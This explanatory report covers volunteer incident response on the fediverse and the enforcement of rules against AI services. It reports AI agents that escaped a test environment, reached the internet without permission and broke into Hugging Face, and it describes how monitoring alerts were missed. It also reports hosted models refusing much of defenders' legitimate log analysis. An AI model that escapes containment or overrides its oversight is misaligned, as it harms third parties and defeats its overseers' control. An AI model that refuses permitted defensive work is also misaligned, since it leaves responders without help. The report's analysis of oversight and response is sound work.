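The two agents on toot.wales turned up during a wave of automated sign-ups that hit many fediverse servers at once. A server's administrators can write their own rules for agents, but they can't stop such a wave alone. Somebody has to work out what is happening, warn other administrators and help them find a fix, and no authority does this for the fediverse. People in computer security faced the same problem decades ago, and volunteer responders now largely copy their solution.

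### How incident response works

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The people trying to stop it had no agreed way of reaching one another, so the US government paid for a permanent coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Many countries and large companies now have teams like it. Their work usually has four steps:

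1. Receive reports at an address that people can find before they need it.
2. Confirm the problem, which means ruling out false alarms and working out who is at risk.
3. Warn people, often starting with those who can make a fix.
4. Coordinate the fix, and keep track of who hasn't applied it.

A response team's main job is to limit the damage during an attack. It is good at noticing breaches and can help identify who is behind them, but it seldom punishes anyone.

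A group with no official powers organised a response to the Conficker worm, which began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. Microsoft had already released a patch, but millions of people hadn't installed it. Each infected computer generated 250 domain names a day and checked them for instructions, so the worm's author could take control by registering just one. Researchers worked out how to predict the names and registered them first, in some cases with their own money. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition of security companies, researchers and organisations that manage domain names, which became known as the Conficker Working Group.

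The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day from 1 April, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. Each infected computer tried 500 of them at random. If the group missed a single name, each computer had a 1% chance of trying it that day, so with five million infected, the author could have taken control of about 50,000 machines. The group couldn't order any country's registry to block a name, so its members asked the registries to do it, and most cooperated.

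But the new version could also pass instructions directly from one infected computer to another. In April the author used this route to install programs that sent spam and sold fake antivirus software, and blocking domain names did not stop this. *Lessons Learned* (2011), a review funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes keeping the author from controlling the network as the group's biggest success and not getting infected computers cleaned as its biggest failure. Millions of machines stayed infected because only their owners could clean them, and many owners didn't know about the infection. Anyone trying to recall an AI model from private computers has the same difficulty.

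Most members of the group worked for security companies, registries or universities, so their employers in effect paid for much of the response. Few fediverse administrators have an employer who pays for such work.

### The sign-up wave of September 2026

Scammers can register accounts in bulk without AI. Mastodon's Renaud Chaput told Krebs on Security (2023) that registrations at mastodon.social jumped from about three a minute to 900 during a cryptocurrency scam in May 2023. Many servers protect themselves by asking applicants why they want to join and having a volunteer read the answers. Language models have weakened this defence because they can write a plausible answer for every account. By June 2026, AI bots were overwhelming the application process, according to fediversereport, a news account covering the network.

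On 30 August, Michael Szell reported that attempted sign-ups at datasci.social, a server for data scientists, had risen by more than 1,000% over the previous weeks, though he didn't say how many there were. The server added a rule that only humans could join. Szell (2026) admitted that the bots "won't care", but a written rule at least saves moderators from arguing about whether a bot has broken a rule.

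In September, administrators on many servers were dealing with bulk registrations that shared a distinctive label, "BoomProtocolProbe". The response went roughly like this:

- 10 September. The administrator of hear-me.social had begun holding back every new username that contained two letters the bots had in common. After rejecting dozens by hand, he set up an automatic filter, which blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. Another administrator announced a fix that took two minutes to apply, but would share it only by private message.
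- 11 September. IFTAS collected the available advice on one page. IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) warned that the attack had changed approach several times over the preceding days and that "each mitigation is quickly overcome".
- 16 September. By this date toot.wales had introduced its charges for agents.
- 21 September. The administrator of mastodon.uno (2026), an Italian server, wrote that some of the better-equipped Mastodon servers had got past the problem. Another Italian server, poliverso.org, was still under attack and had gone offline several times in a few days.
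- 24 September. By now Mastodon's engineers had announced that they were looking for a lasting solution. They warned that it would probably need deep changes to the sign-up process, which might stop people from joining through existing apps. In the meantime, they sent administrators to IFTAS's page.

It isn't certain how much of this was done by AI. Szell and the Italian administrator both blamed AI bots, but IFTAS doesn't say on its page what was behind the accounts. A person with an ordinary script could have changed tactics whenever a filter started working, with much the same effect on the volunteers.

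### Warn everyone, or keep the fix secret?

IFTAS asked administrators not to publish too much detail, because the attacker might be reading their posts and adapting. It suggested using private groups, email and other back channels instead. Sharing a fix privately keeps it working for longer, but fewer servers get to use it.

Suppose an attack affects 1,000 servers, and a fix works until the attacker learns about it. If administrators publish the fix, all 1,000 servers can use it, but it fails after one day, which gives 1,000 server-days of protection. If they share it privately, perhaps 200 servers get it and it lasts ten days, which gives 2,000 server-days. Sharing it privately gives more protection in total, although 800 servers get none. But if someone leaks the private fix after three days, it gives only 600 server-days, fewer than publishing it would have.

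The servers left out of private groups are probably the ones that most need help, since a new administrator who works alone is unlikely to belong to one. IFTAS's page shows how hard it is to reach every administrator while keeping defenses hidden from attackers. It asked for discretion but also reproduced the hear-me.social filter in full, where any administrator could copy it and the attacker could read it.

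Security teams partly address this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share a warning. Red restricts it to named people, and clear allows anyone to share it. IFTAS uses these labels at its Social Web ISAC, an information-sharing centre for server operators. With the labels, a team can publish a general warning at once and give the technical details to a smaller group.

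IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), a warning published on 5 December with the "clear" label, describes a Russian state-sponsored network that opens accounts to spread thousands of copies of the same posts, hoping to flood language models with pro-Russian content. IFTAS had followed the network on the fediverse for more than a year. Its *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* reported 2,500 accounts by April 2026. In November the network turned to servers that use the AT Protocol, the technology behind Bluesky.

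In that case, some servers did not remove the accounts despite the warning, and IFTAS had no power to make them. Other servers can be persuaded. During a spam wave in 2024, volunteers contacted the servers that spammers were using, and roughly half had soon changed their registration settings and deleted the spam, according to an IFTAS post in *Reminder to Fedi admins that are moderating the spam wave*. Administrators who don't respond may be blocklisted, but somebody has to try to contact them first.

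The next wave came in October 2026 and used hijacked accounts. IFTAS's *"share.google" Spam* (2026) describes messages that each mentioned 30 to 40 people and included a link, with some reports that the links led to malware. Filters on new sign-ups didn't help because the accounts already existed. One administrator suspended hundreds of the accounts in 48 hours, only two of them on his own server. Hof (2026) explains in *Fediverse Report* that moderators at another server, TechHub, couldn't simply ban every account sending spam, because the accounts belonged to legitimate users. Some of the same volunteers were also dealing that month with an urgent flaw in PHP, a programming language many websites use. Bonn.social temporarily shut down its services because of the flaw.

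### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Professional responders have more money and staff than volunteers, but they can also miss warnings or not know whom to call. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Both companies published accounts of the response.

| Date in 2026 | What the responders saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw test agents reaching the internet without permission |
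| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI's responders opened a security incident, then rebuilt the affected system |
| 9–13 July | The intrusion took place, and Hugging Face detected it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
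| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in its evidence and contacted the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The first two rows come from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and most of the others come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

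Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) says that its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and that a combination of these signals revealed the attack. The exact day of detection is unclear. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the attack ended two days after detection, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July if the attack ended on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

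OpenAI called on 20 July, eleven days after the intrusion began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. The companies confirmed the link by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, and had come across one of OpenAI's internal addresses in its own investigation.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. The statement also left out the warnings from May and June. In its later report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

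OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Nobody can rerun the events of July to check this, but the 30-minute rule is sensible even if the claim is too optimistic. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the breach, recommends something similar in an article for SANS, a security-training organisation. He wants every agent to have a named human owner and someone authorised in advance to shut it down.

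Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion, but neither company credits the police with finding the link to OpenAI. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, about six weeks after the attack. An investigation on that timetable may still lead to a penalty, but it can't help people trying to contain an intrusion over a weekend.

### Did closed models refuse to help the defenders?

According to Hugging Face's own disclosure, its responders wanted AI models to help them reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models that companies offer over the internet. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

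The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive data from leaving the company.

The first disclosure didn't name the models that refused. Hugging Face later reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). So the models may have helped with some of it. OpenAI's July statement confirms that Hugging Face was using open models when the two teams made contact, but doesn't mention the refusals.

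Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, so it has reason to tell this story. But it also wrote that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends preparing for emergencies by choosing and testing a model that can run on one's own machines. Another solution is vetted access, and OpenAI later let Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models. A company can apply for this access in advance, but an unpaid administrator with 80 members may struggle to prove that they are a defender, and may not have the hardware to run a large open model either.

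GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would process attack code, which can also make it useful to an attacker. This makes it harder to decide whether hosts should carry models without safeguards. Vetted access to closed models would meet more of the defenders' needs if providers could approve them within hours.

### Can people report a flaw before it becomes an incident?

In the weeks after the intrusion, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. Companies that have the same kind of accident could learn from each other's reports if somebody collects them.

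The AI Incident Database, which contains the Matplotlib case described earlier, has collected reports of harm or near-harm involving AI since 2020. Anyone can submit a report. Editors review submissions, group reports of the same event, and record who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. Nobody named in an entry has to reply or fix anything. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so it can't include an accident that a company keeps to itself, and a rise in entries may only mean that journalists are paying more attention.

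Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a way to deal with problems earlier. They focus on flaws, which are conditions that could lead to harm, whether or not anyone has been hurt yet. Their proposal has three parts:

1. Researchers use a standard form. It states which system has the flaw, how to reproduce it and who might suffer, and the researcher follows agreed rules while testing.
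2. AI developers set up programmes to receive these reports, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules.
3. A coordination centre passes each report to everyone who may need to act. A trick that defeats one company's model often works on its competitors' models too, and a researcher shouldn't have to find the right contact at each company.

Software security already works much like this. When OpenAI investigated the July intrusion, it found flaws in a program made by JFrog. It reported them privately, helped JFrog reproduce them, and checked the patches. But no outside body was set up to receive a report about the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, reviewed it because OpenAI arranged for them to.

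Companies and legislators have taken up parts of the idea. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise to protect good-faith researchers. It binds only the AI developers that adopt it. Since the same month, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That requirement covers a narrow set of incidents and doesn't require developers to respond to outsiders who find flaws.

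Two US representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require reports only of certain grave events that occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The intrusion began inside a structured test, so a company could argue that this wording exempted it from reporting. An exception only for accidents that stay inside the test environment would make more sense, since developers need room to find problems.

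### How much can volunteers handle?

The people who responded to the September sign-ups also had their usual work to do. IFTAS's *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2025) is the best available source on that work. Its respondents came from 184 services that hosted about 7 million accounts, roughly 42% of all known accounts on the fediverse's shared protocol.

| | IFTAS's 2025 survey |
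|---|---|
| Moderators | 290 |
| Active accounts per moderator | About 3,500, up from 1,200 a year earlier |
| Services with moderation around the clock | 16.8% |
| Services that pay moderators | 8% |
| Moderators reporting trauma or burnout | One in five |
| Moderators who started that year | 8.6%, down from 18.4% in 2024 |

The workload figure doesn't prove that a typical moderator's work has tripled. IFTAS notes that the change could partly reflect a different mix of services in the survey. Averages are also misleading here because servers vary so much in size, and almost half of the respondents ran services with fewer than 100 accounts. If one person looks after 50 accounts and a team of ten looks after 500,000, the average is about 45,000 accounts per moderator. That is close to the team's actual load of 50,000 each, but far from the load of the person working alone.

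IFTAS's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports one moderator for every 24,288 accounts, compared with one for every 6,167 in 2023. The 24,288 figure includes abandoned accounts, so it doesn't contradict the figure of 3,500.

The share of moderators reporting trauma or burnout has stayed at about one in five since 2023. The pressure may be stable, or people who burn out may leave and so never answer the next survey. IFTAS found a sharp fall in the number of moderators with three to six years' experience, which fits the second explanation. But people who are struggling may be more likely to fill in a survey about what moderators need, which would push the figure up.

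Attacks are hard on volunteers partly because they can come at any hour. Covering all 168 hours of a week would take 34 volunteers giving five hours each, but the average service in the survey has fewer than two moderators. Moreover, 45% of respondents handled at least three of the four main jobs: moderation, technical administration, community management and legal work. One told IFTAS, "There is no backup. If I disappear for a week, everything piles up".

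Automation can take over some of the routine work. By April 2026, toot.wales was testing a tool that manages spam accounts automatically, because even its relatively large team wasn't catching everything as fast as it wanted, according to FediForum's *Stefan’s Awesome Admin Tool for automated spam account management and other stuff* (2026). Such a tool helps most with repetitive spam, but somebody still has to respond when the attacker changes tactics or the tool suspends a real person.

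The survey closed before the September wave. IFTAS ran it again in 2026 under a new name. The announcement, *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026), reported that automated spam and disinformation had overtaken user reports as the biggest daily drain on operators. Hof's news summary for October 2026 includes a new IFTAS report on the challenges moderators face.

### Who pays for the responders?

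The services that shared their finances with IFTAS in 2025 raised a combined $13,933 a month in donations, about 65% of their fixed costs of $21,402. Those costs did not include pay for anyone's time. Administrators presumably cover much of the shortfall themselves, so a server can lose its moderators and its funding at once if one person quits.

IFTAS has the same weakness. In *IFTAS's Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work (2025)*, its director, Jaz-Michael King, said he had never taken a salary from IFTAS and could work there full-time because of his wife's income. IFTAS had raised over $400,000 in 18 months, but a year of approaching foundations and companies in 2024 brought in just under $10,000, mostly from crowdfunding. Funders told King that the work was vital but didn't match their current goals.

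In March 2025 IFTAS (2025) closed several services. It stopped developing its blocklist tool, FediCheck, and released the code so that others could run it. It also ended a service that protected at-risk moderators from harassment. By the time of the 2025 survey report, IFTAS depended on one full-time staff member, who was unpaid. In September 2026, Mastodon's engineers were sending administrators to IFTAS for help.

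King's case shows that one determined person can keep a warning centre going for years. Relying on one person is risky, though, because illness or a change in the family's income could end the work. The companies that make fediverse software and the larger servers that benefit from the warnings could jointly fund a few paid responders. IFTAS's blocklists and advice would then be less likely to disappear during an attack.

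### Why volunteers shouldn't scan for child abuse images alone

IFTAS's most expensive project was a service that helped servers detect and report images of child sexual abuse. Its basic technology cost more than $60,000 a year, and everything IFTAS raised through its 2024 outreach would have paid for about two months of that. With the legal work and human review needed to run the service properly, the organisation's budget for 2025–26 came to $1.2 million, but it had applied for grants worth $300,000. The service closed in March 2025, even though moderators had consistently named this detection as their greatest need. Servers that had used it had to find a replacement or do the work themselves.

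Legal risk is much of the burden on volunteers. In the United States, a service that learns of apparent child abuse material must report it to a national clearing house and preserve the evidence, but possessing such material is otherwise a serious crime. A volunteer may destroy evidence by deleting an image at once, or commit an offence by saving a copy in the wrong place or sending it to a colleague for a second opinion. The rules differ between countries, and a server's administrator, machines and members may each be in a different one. Few volunteers have a lawyer to ask. Only 30% of the survey's respondents moderated for a registered business, and 5% of those businesses provided liability insurance.

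Scanning software can't fully replace human reviewers. It usually looks for the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A newly generated AI image matches none of them, so a service also needs software that estimates what a picture shows. Those estimates are sometimes wrong, and a false report could lead the police to an innocent parent, so a person has to look at the image.

Reviewing distressing images can cause lasting harm. A well-run company can train reviewers, limit their hours, blur images by default and pay for counselling, but a volunteer who runs a server alone has no one to take over the reviewing. IFTAS links persistent burnout among volunteers to a lack of training and support, isolation, and repeated exposure to distressing material.

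## Who can act against a service run from another country, and how fast?

Volunteers who shouldn't handle abuse images alone and victims whose complaints a website ignores have to pass the case to someone with more power. If the website operates from another country, they can turn to regulators or to the companies it depends on, such as payment processors and hosts. Regulators can investigate and impose fines, but collecting a fine abroad is hard. The companies can stop serving the website wherever it is, sometimes within a day.

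### Four cases compared

Official action can be slow because a regulator lacks jurisdiction, needs evidence, must follow a procedure, or faces a company that refuses to comply.

| Case | Start | First official step | First change | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | 2 January 2026, India orders X to act | 9 January 2026, X limits the chatbot to paying users | Procedure |
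| Clearview AI's face database | January 2020, when the press exposed it | January 2021, Hamburg's regulator orders the deletion of one man's data | No general change known in the EU by October 2025 | Refusal to comply |
| 4chan | March 2025, when its UK duties began | June 2025, Ofcom opens an investigation | None known by October 2026 | Refusal to comply, backed by US law |
| AI agents that left their test environments | July 2026 | August 2026, the European Commission sends its first formal questions to AI developers | By August 2026, OpenAI changes its own alert rules | Evidence, then doubts about jurisdiction |

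### Grok changed before any regulator ruled

In late December 2025 the social network X made it easy to edit photographs on the site by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot. Many people asked it to undress women and children, and Grok posted the results in public replies. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett) cites an estimate of 3 million sexualised images within days. The estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated from a sample and put the number showing children at about 23,000.

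X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers on 9 January, but free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia did so the day after. At about the same time, Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Later that month xAI announced technical restrictions on what Grok would generate, and Indonesia and Malaysia had lifted their blocks by early February.

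The first serious change took about three weeks. Nobody can separate the effect of the blocks from that of the investigations and the bad press, but a government can at least impose a block before proving a case. The change was also incomplete. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes were still on Grok's website and people were openly sharing guides to getting around the restrictions, according to a *WIRED* investigation summarised in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

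The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The investigation had no outcome by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called it a test of whether the law works. A lack of evidence or jurisdiction doesn't explain the ten-month delay, because the images were public and the company has customers and obligations in the EU. The Commission has to show that X failed to assess and reduce the risks, and X has the right to see the file and reply. Some evidence of the failure to assess risks comes from X's three annual risk reports. Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

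In another case under the same law, the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings about scam advertisements 31 months later, on 3 December 2026, according to its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still respond before any fine. At the same speed, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in August 2028. The Commission can move faster. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million in a different case, which it had opened two years earlier.

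### Clearview and 4chan didn't pay

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs of faces from the web and built a search engine that police can use to identify people. *The New York Times* exposed it in January 2020, and privacy groups complained to regulators in five European countries in May 2021. Italy fined the company €20 million in early 2022, and Greece and France imposed the same amount later that year. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the EU total to €95.7 million.

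Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, saying that Clearview was still ignoring the EU's regulators. Criminal law might work better because authorities can act against managers personally if they travel to Europe.

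In Britain, a dispute over jurisdiction caused the delay. The data-protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the following year because the company's customers were foreign police forces, but a higher tribunal sided with the regulator in October 2025. Clearview was easier to act against in its own country. The American Civil Liberties Union sued it in Illinois in May 2020, and two years later Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States.

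4chan, an American forum, has been more openly defiant. British duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Ofcom opened its investigation in June and fined the site £20,000 in October for not answering questions. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, mostly for not checking users' ages. When Ofcom asked again for payment, the forum's lawyer replied with an AI-generated image of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. None of this was specifically about AI, although people use one of 4chan's boards to request the fake nudes that Cui and colleagues studied.

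The lawyer, Preston Byrne, had also sued Ofcom in the United States. The court dismissed the case but made remarks that help 4chan. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes the judge as noting that American courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and needn't enforce foreign penalties. Byrne is not a neutral source, and the court didn't decide whether these fines violate the Constitution. But Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that if foreign courts get in the way, the regulator may at some point have to accept that it won't recover the money.

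Like 4chan, most providers fined by Ofcom had not paid by the time its online safety director, Griffiths (2026), wrote to a House of Lords committee. The letter reported 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of that amount. If a company has no British assets, Ofcom has to find assets or people elsewhere and hope that a local court will recognise a British judgment. Some companies deliberately register in places that require very little disclosure.

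Unpaid fines can still change behaviour. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) relays a report that four of the nine non-payers had blocked British users, while three were operating as before. Blocking protects British users from the site, but does not help a British woman whose fake nudes remain visible everywhere else. Byrne also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If he is right, open defiance is rare, and Ofcom has more influence than its record of collecting fines suggests.

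### The Commission's inquiry into escaped agents

OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July 2026. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission couldn't have penalised either company that month because its powers to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models only began on 2 August.

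It used them for the first time in late August, when it sent formal questions to developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the developers. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received such questions after the Commission's AI Office decided that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission then asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

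On 6 December, 150 days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

Much of the delay comes from gathering evidence, because the companies hold the records of what their agents did. Jurisdiction is also disputed, because the AI Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that this covers tests of a model before release. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Act might not cover accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the damage happened before the company had sold anything.

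OpenAI changed its rules for serious alerts without waiting for the Commission's decision. It had an obvious interest in avoiding another such accident, whatever the outcome.

### What the AI Act can do, and what it can't reach

If a developer of a general-purpose model doesn't cooperate, the Commission can increase the pressure in stages:

1. It asks for information formally. If the company doesn't answer, a second request can lead to a fine for silence.
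2. It evaluates the model itself.
3. It tells the company to take specific measures, and can restrict the model's sale in the EU.
4. It fines the company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers should work best against a company like OpenAI, which earns money in Europe and would lose a lot if it had to leave. Even with such companies, the Commission depends heavily on what they report about themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups call for the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results.

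The Act does much less about a person who runs downloaded weights at home, because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It also places no general duty on payment companies to stop serving those who break it.

The EU's ban on undressing tools, also part of the Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online that afternoon, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten had received over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU.

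It is far too early to judge a ban from one afternoon, but the only site that seemed to be gone operated under Estonian law, so an EU authority could easily act against it. An operator with no assets in Europe can ignore a €35 million fine, just as Clearview ignored its fines.

### What payment firms, app stores and hosts can withdraw

An undressing site usually relies on other companies for customers, payment processing and servers. Most of these companies can end their contracts with the site without going to court.

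| Company | What it can withdraw | What the site loses | How the site can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card network or payment processor | Card payments | Customers who won't pay any other way | Take cryptocurrency or find a less careful processor |
| App store | The app's listing and updates | New installations and in-app payments | Operate as a website |
| Search engine | Links in its results | Visitors who don't know the address | Advertise on social media and in chat groups |
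| Domain registrar | The site's web address | Every link and bookmark that leads to it | Register a new name |
| Cloud provider | Computing power, storage or protection from attacks | The whole site, until it moves | Rent machines elsewhere |
| Sign-in provider | A button for logging in with an existing account | Easy registration | Set up its own accounts |

Taking away a site's servers or cutting off its payments usually hurts the operator most, because the operator then has to rebuild or lose income. Seizing the domain usually does less, since a new web address is cheap and the old one can still appear in search results. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, Google still listed pages on domains that were no longer available, for example because authorities had seized them.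 The paper calls for search engines to remove all results for a domain once it has been seized.

Payment companies have little to gain from keeping such customers. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate that undressing sites earn about $36 million a year. If all of that went through cards at a 3% fee, the whole payment industry would earn roughly $1.1 million a year. One investigation by a regulator could cost a card company more than that, so it makes sense to drop the customer.

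App stores have a stronger reason to tolerate undressing apps. Apple and Google both forbid them, but the apps that came up in one watchdog's searches of their stores had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, according to Harlan and colleagues. At their usual maximum commission of 30%, the stores would have earned up to about $37 million. That is tiny for Apple or Google, and some users may have wanted the apps for other purposes.

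A supplier can withdraw its service quickly and still have little effect. Apple suspended Clearview's developer account in February 2020, about six weeks after the press exposed the company and almost a year before the order from Hamburg. Clearview kept operating because police forces can buy software without an app store.

### What payment companies wanted from Civitai

Civitai depended on card payments much more than Clearview depended on Apple. In April 2025 the site banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and tightened its rules on real people, saying its payment partners required changes. Its card processor still stopped serving it on 20 May. According to Civitai, some payment companies regarded any AI site with explicit user-made content as high-risk, even if the content was legal.

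Days later, Civitai banned models and images of real people. No court had found any of the models illegal, and the site also removed lawful material because payment companies were worried about risk.

Some models survived the ban. Users moved about 5,000 to Hugging Face, equal to about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, mostly on Civitai. Private copies and smaller archives would add to the number that survived.

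Ding and colleagues asked whether the ban also led to fewer undressing apps, since many apps use models shared on such sites. They concluded that nobody can tell, because no shared database tracks models, apps and websites over time. They propose creating one, which would be worth having before the next payment company acts, because measuring what changed requires counts from both before and after.

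### Do undressing sites stay closed?

After earlier closures, some users moved to other services and others quit, but nobody recorded how many did each. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in February 2018, when it had over 90,000 members. Many of them moved to a site called MrDeepFakes, which had more than 650,000 users by 2025. The ban probably didn't cause most of that growth, because the software became far better and easier to use over those seven years. The makers of DeepNude, an early undressing program, withdrew it under public pressure, but its code soon appeared on GitHub.

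MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, and lost data made it impossible to continue. Ding and colleagues treat this as evidence that providers can shut down such sites, and they expect withdrawing service to work about as well against undressing apps.

That seems too optimistic. Nobody has publicly identified the provider or its reasons. MrDeepFakes closed about a week after Congress passed the Take It Down Act, when its operators had other reasons to stop. It also had years of videos and discussions to lose, whereas an undressing site mostly needs a model and a payment page, which its owner can set up again on another company's servers.

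San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 undressing sites in August 2024, and Ding and colleagues report that ten have since shut down. Before the suit, the 16 sites had received about 200 million visits in six months, or roughly 33 million a month. In October 2026, the ten largest sites received 38 million. These figures suggest that closing ten sites didn't shrink the market for long, but they can't show that the lawsuit failed, because the two counts cover different sites and may use different methods.

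A better test would count visits to all known undressing sites before and after a supplier withdraws, and compare them with visits to sites that kept the same supplier. The total would fall if some customers gave up and stay level if they only changed sites.

### Three ways to join official and private enforcement

Private companies can act quickly, but they often lack the incentive that slower-moving regulators have. There are several ways to combine the companies' speed with the regulators' incentive.

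The EU's Digital Services Act creates trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. A national authority grants the status to groups that show they are expert, accurate and independent of platforms. A hotline for victims of intimate-image abuse could qualify. The platform still decides whether to remove the material, and a flagger that sends many poor reports can lose its status.

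A trusted flagger therefore makes violations quicker to notice and easier to judge, without having to penalise anybody. But platforms that are small businesses have no duty to prioritise its reports, and much of the harm is on small sites, often based offshore. Shultz and colleagues also note that American and British rules now allow 48 hours for removing such images, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline. Even a report that gets priority can therefore be left waiting in the EU.

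Outside auditors can do some of a regulator's investigating. X's reports left out Grok, so outsiders had to produce the public estimates of how many images Grok made. AI Forensics' audit of Hugging Face prompted questions from a US senator within two days. Such audits help most if the researchers publish their method and keep their records, because a company facing a fine will challenge both.

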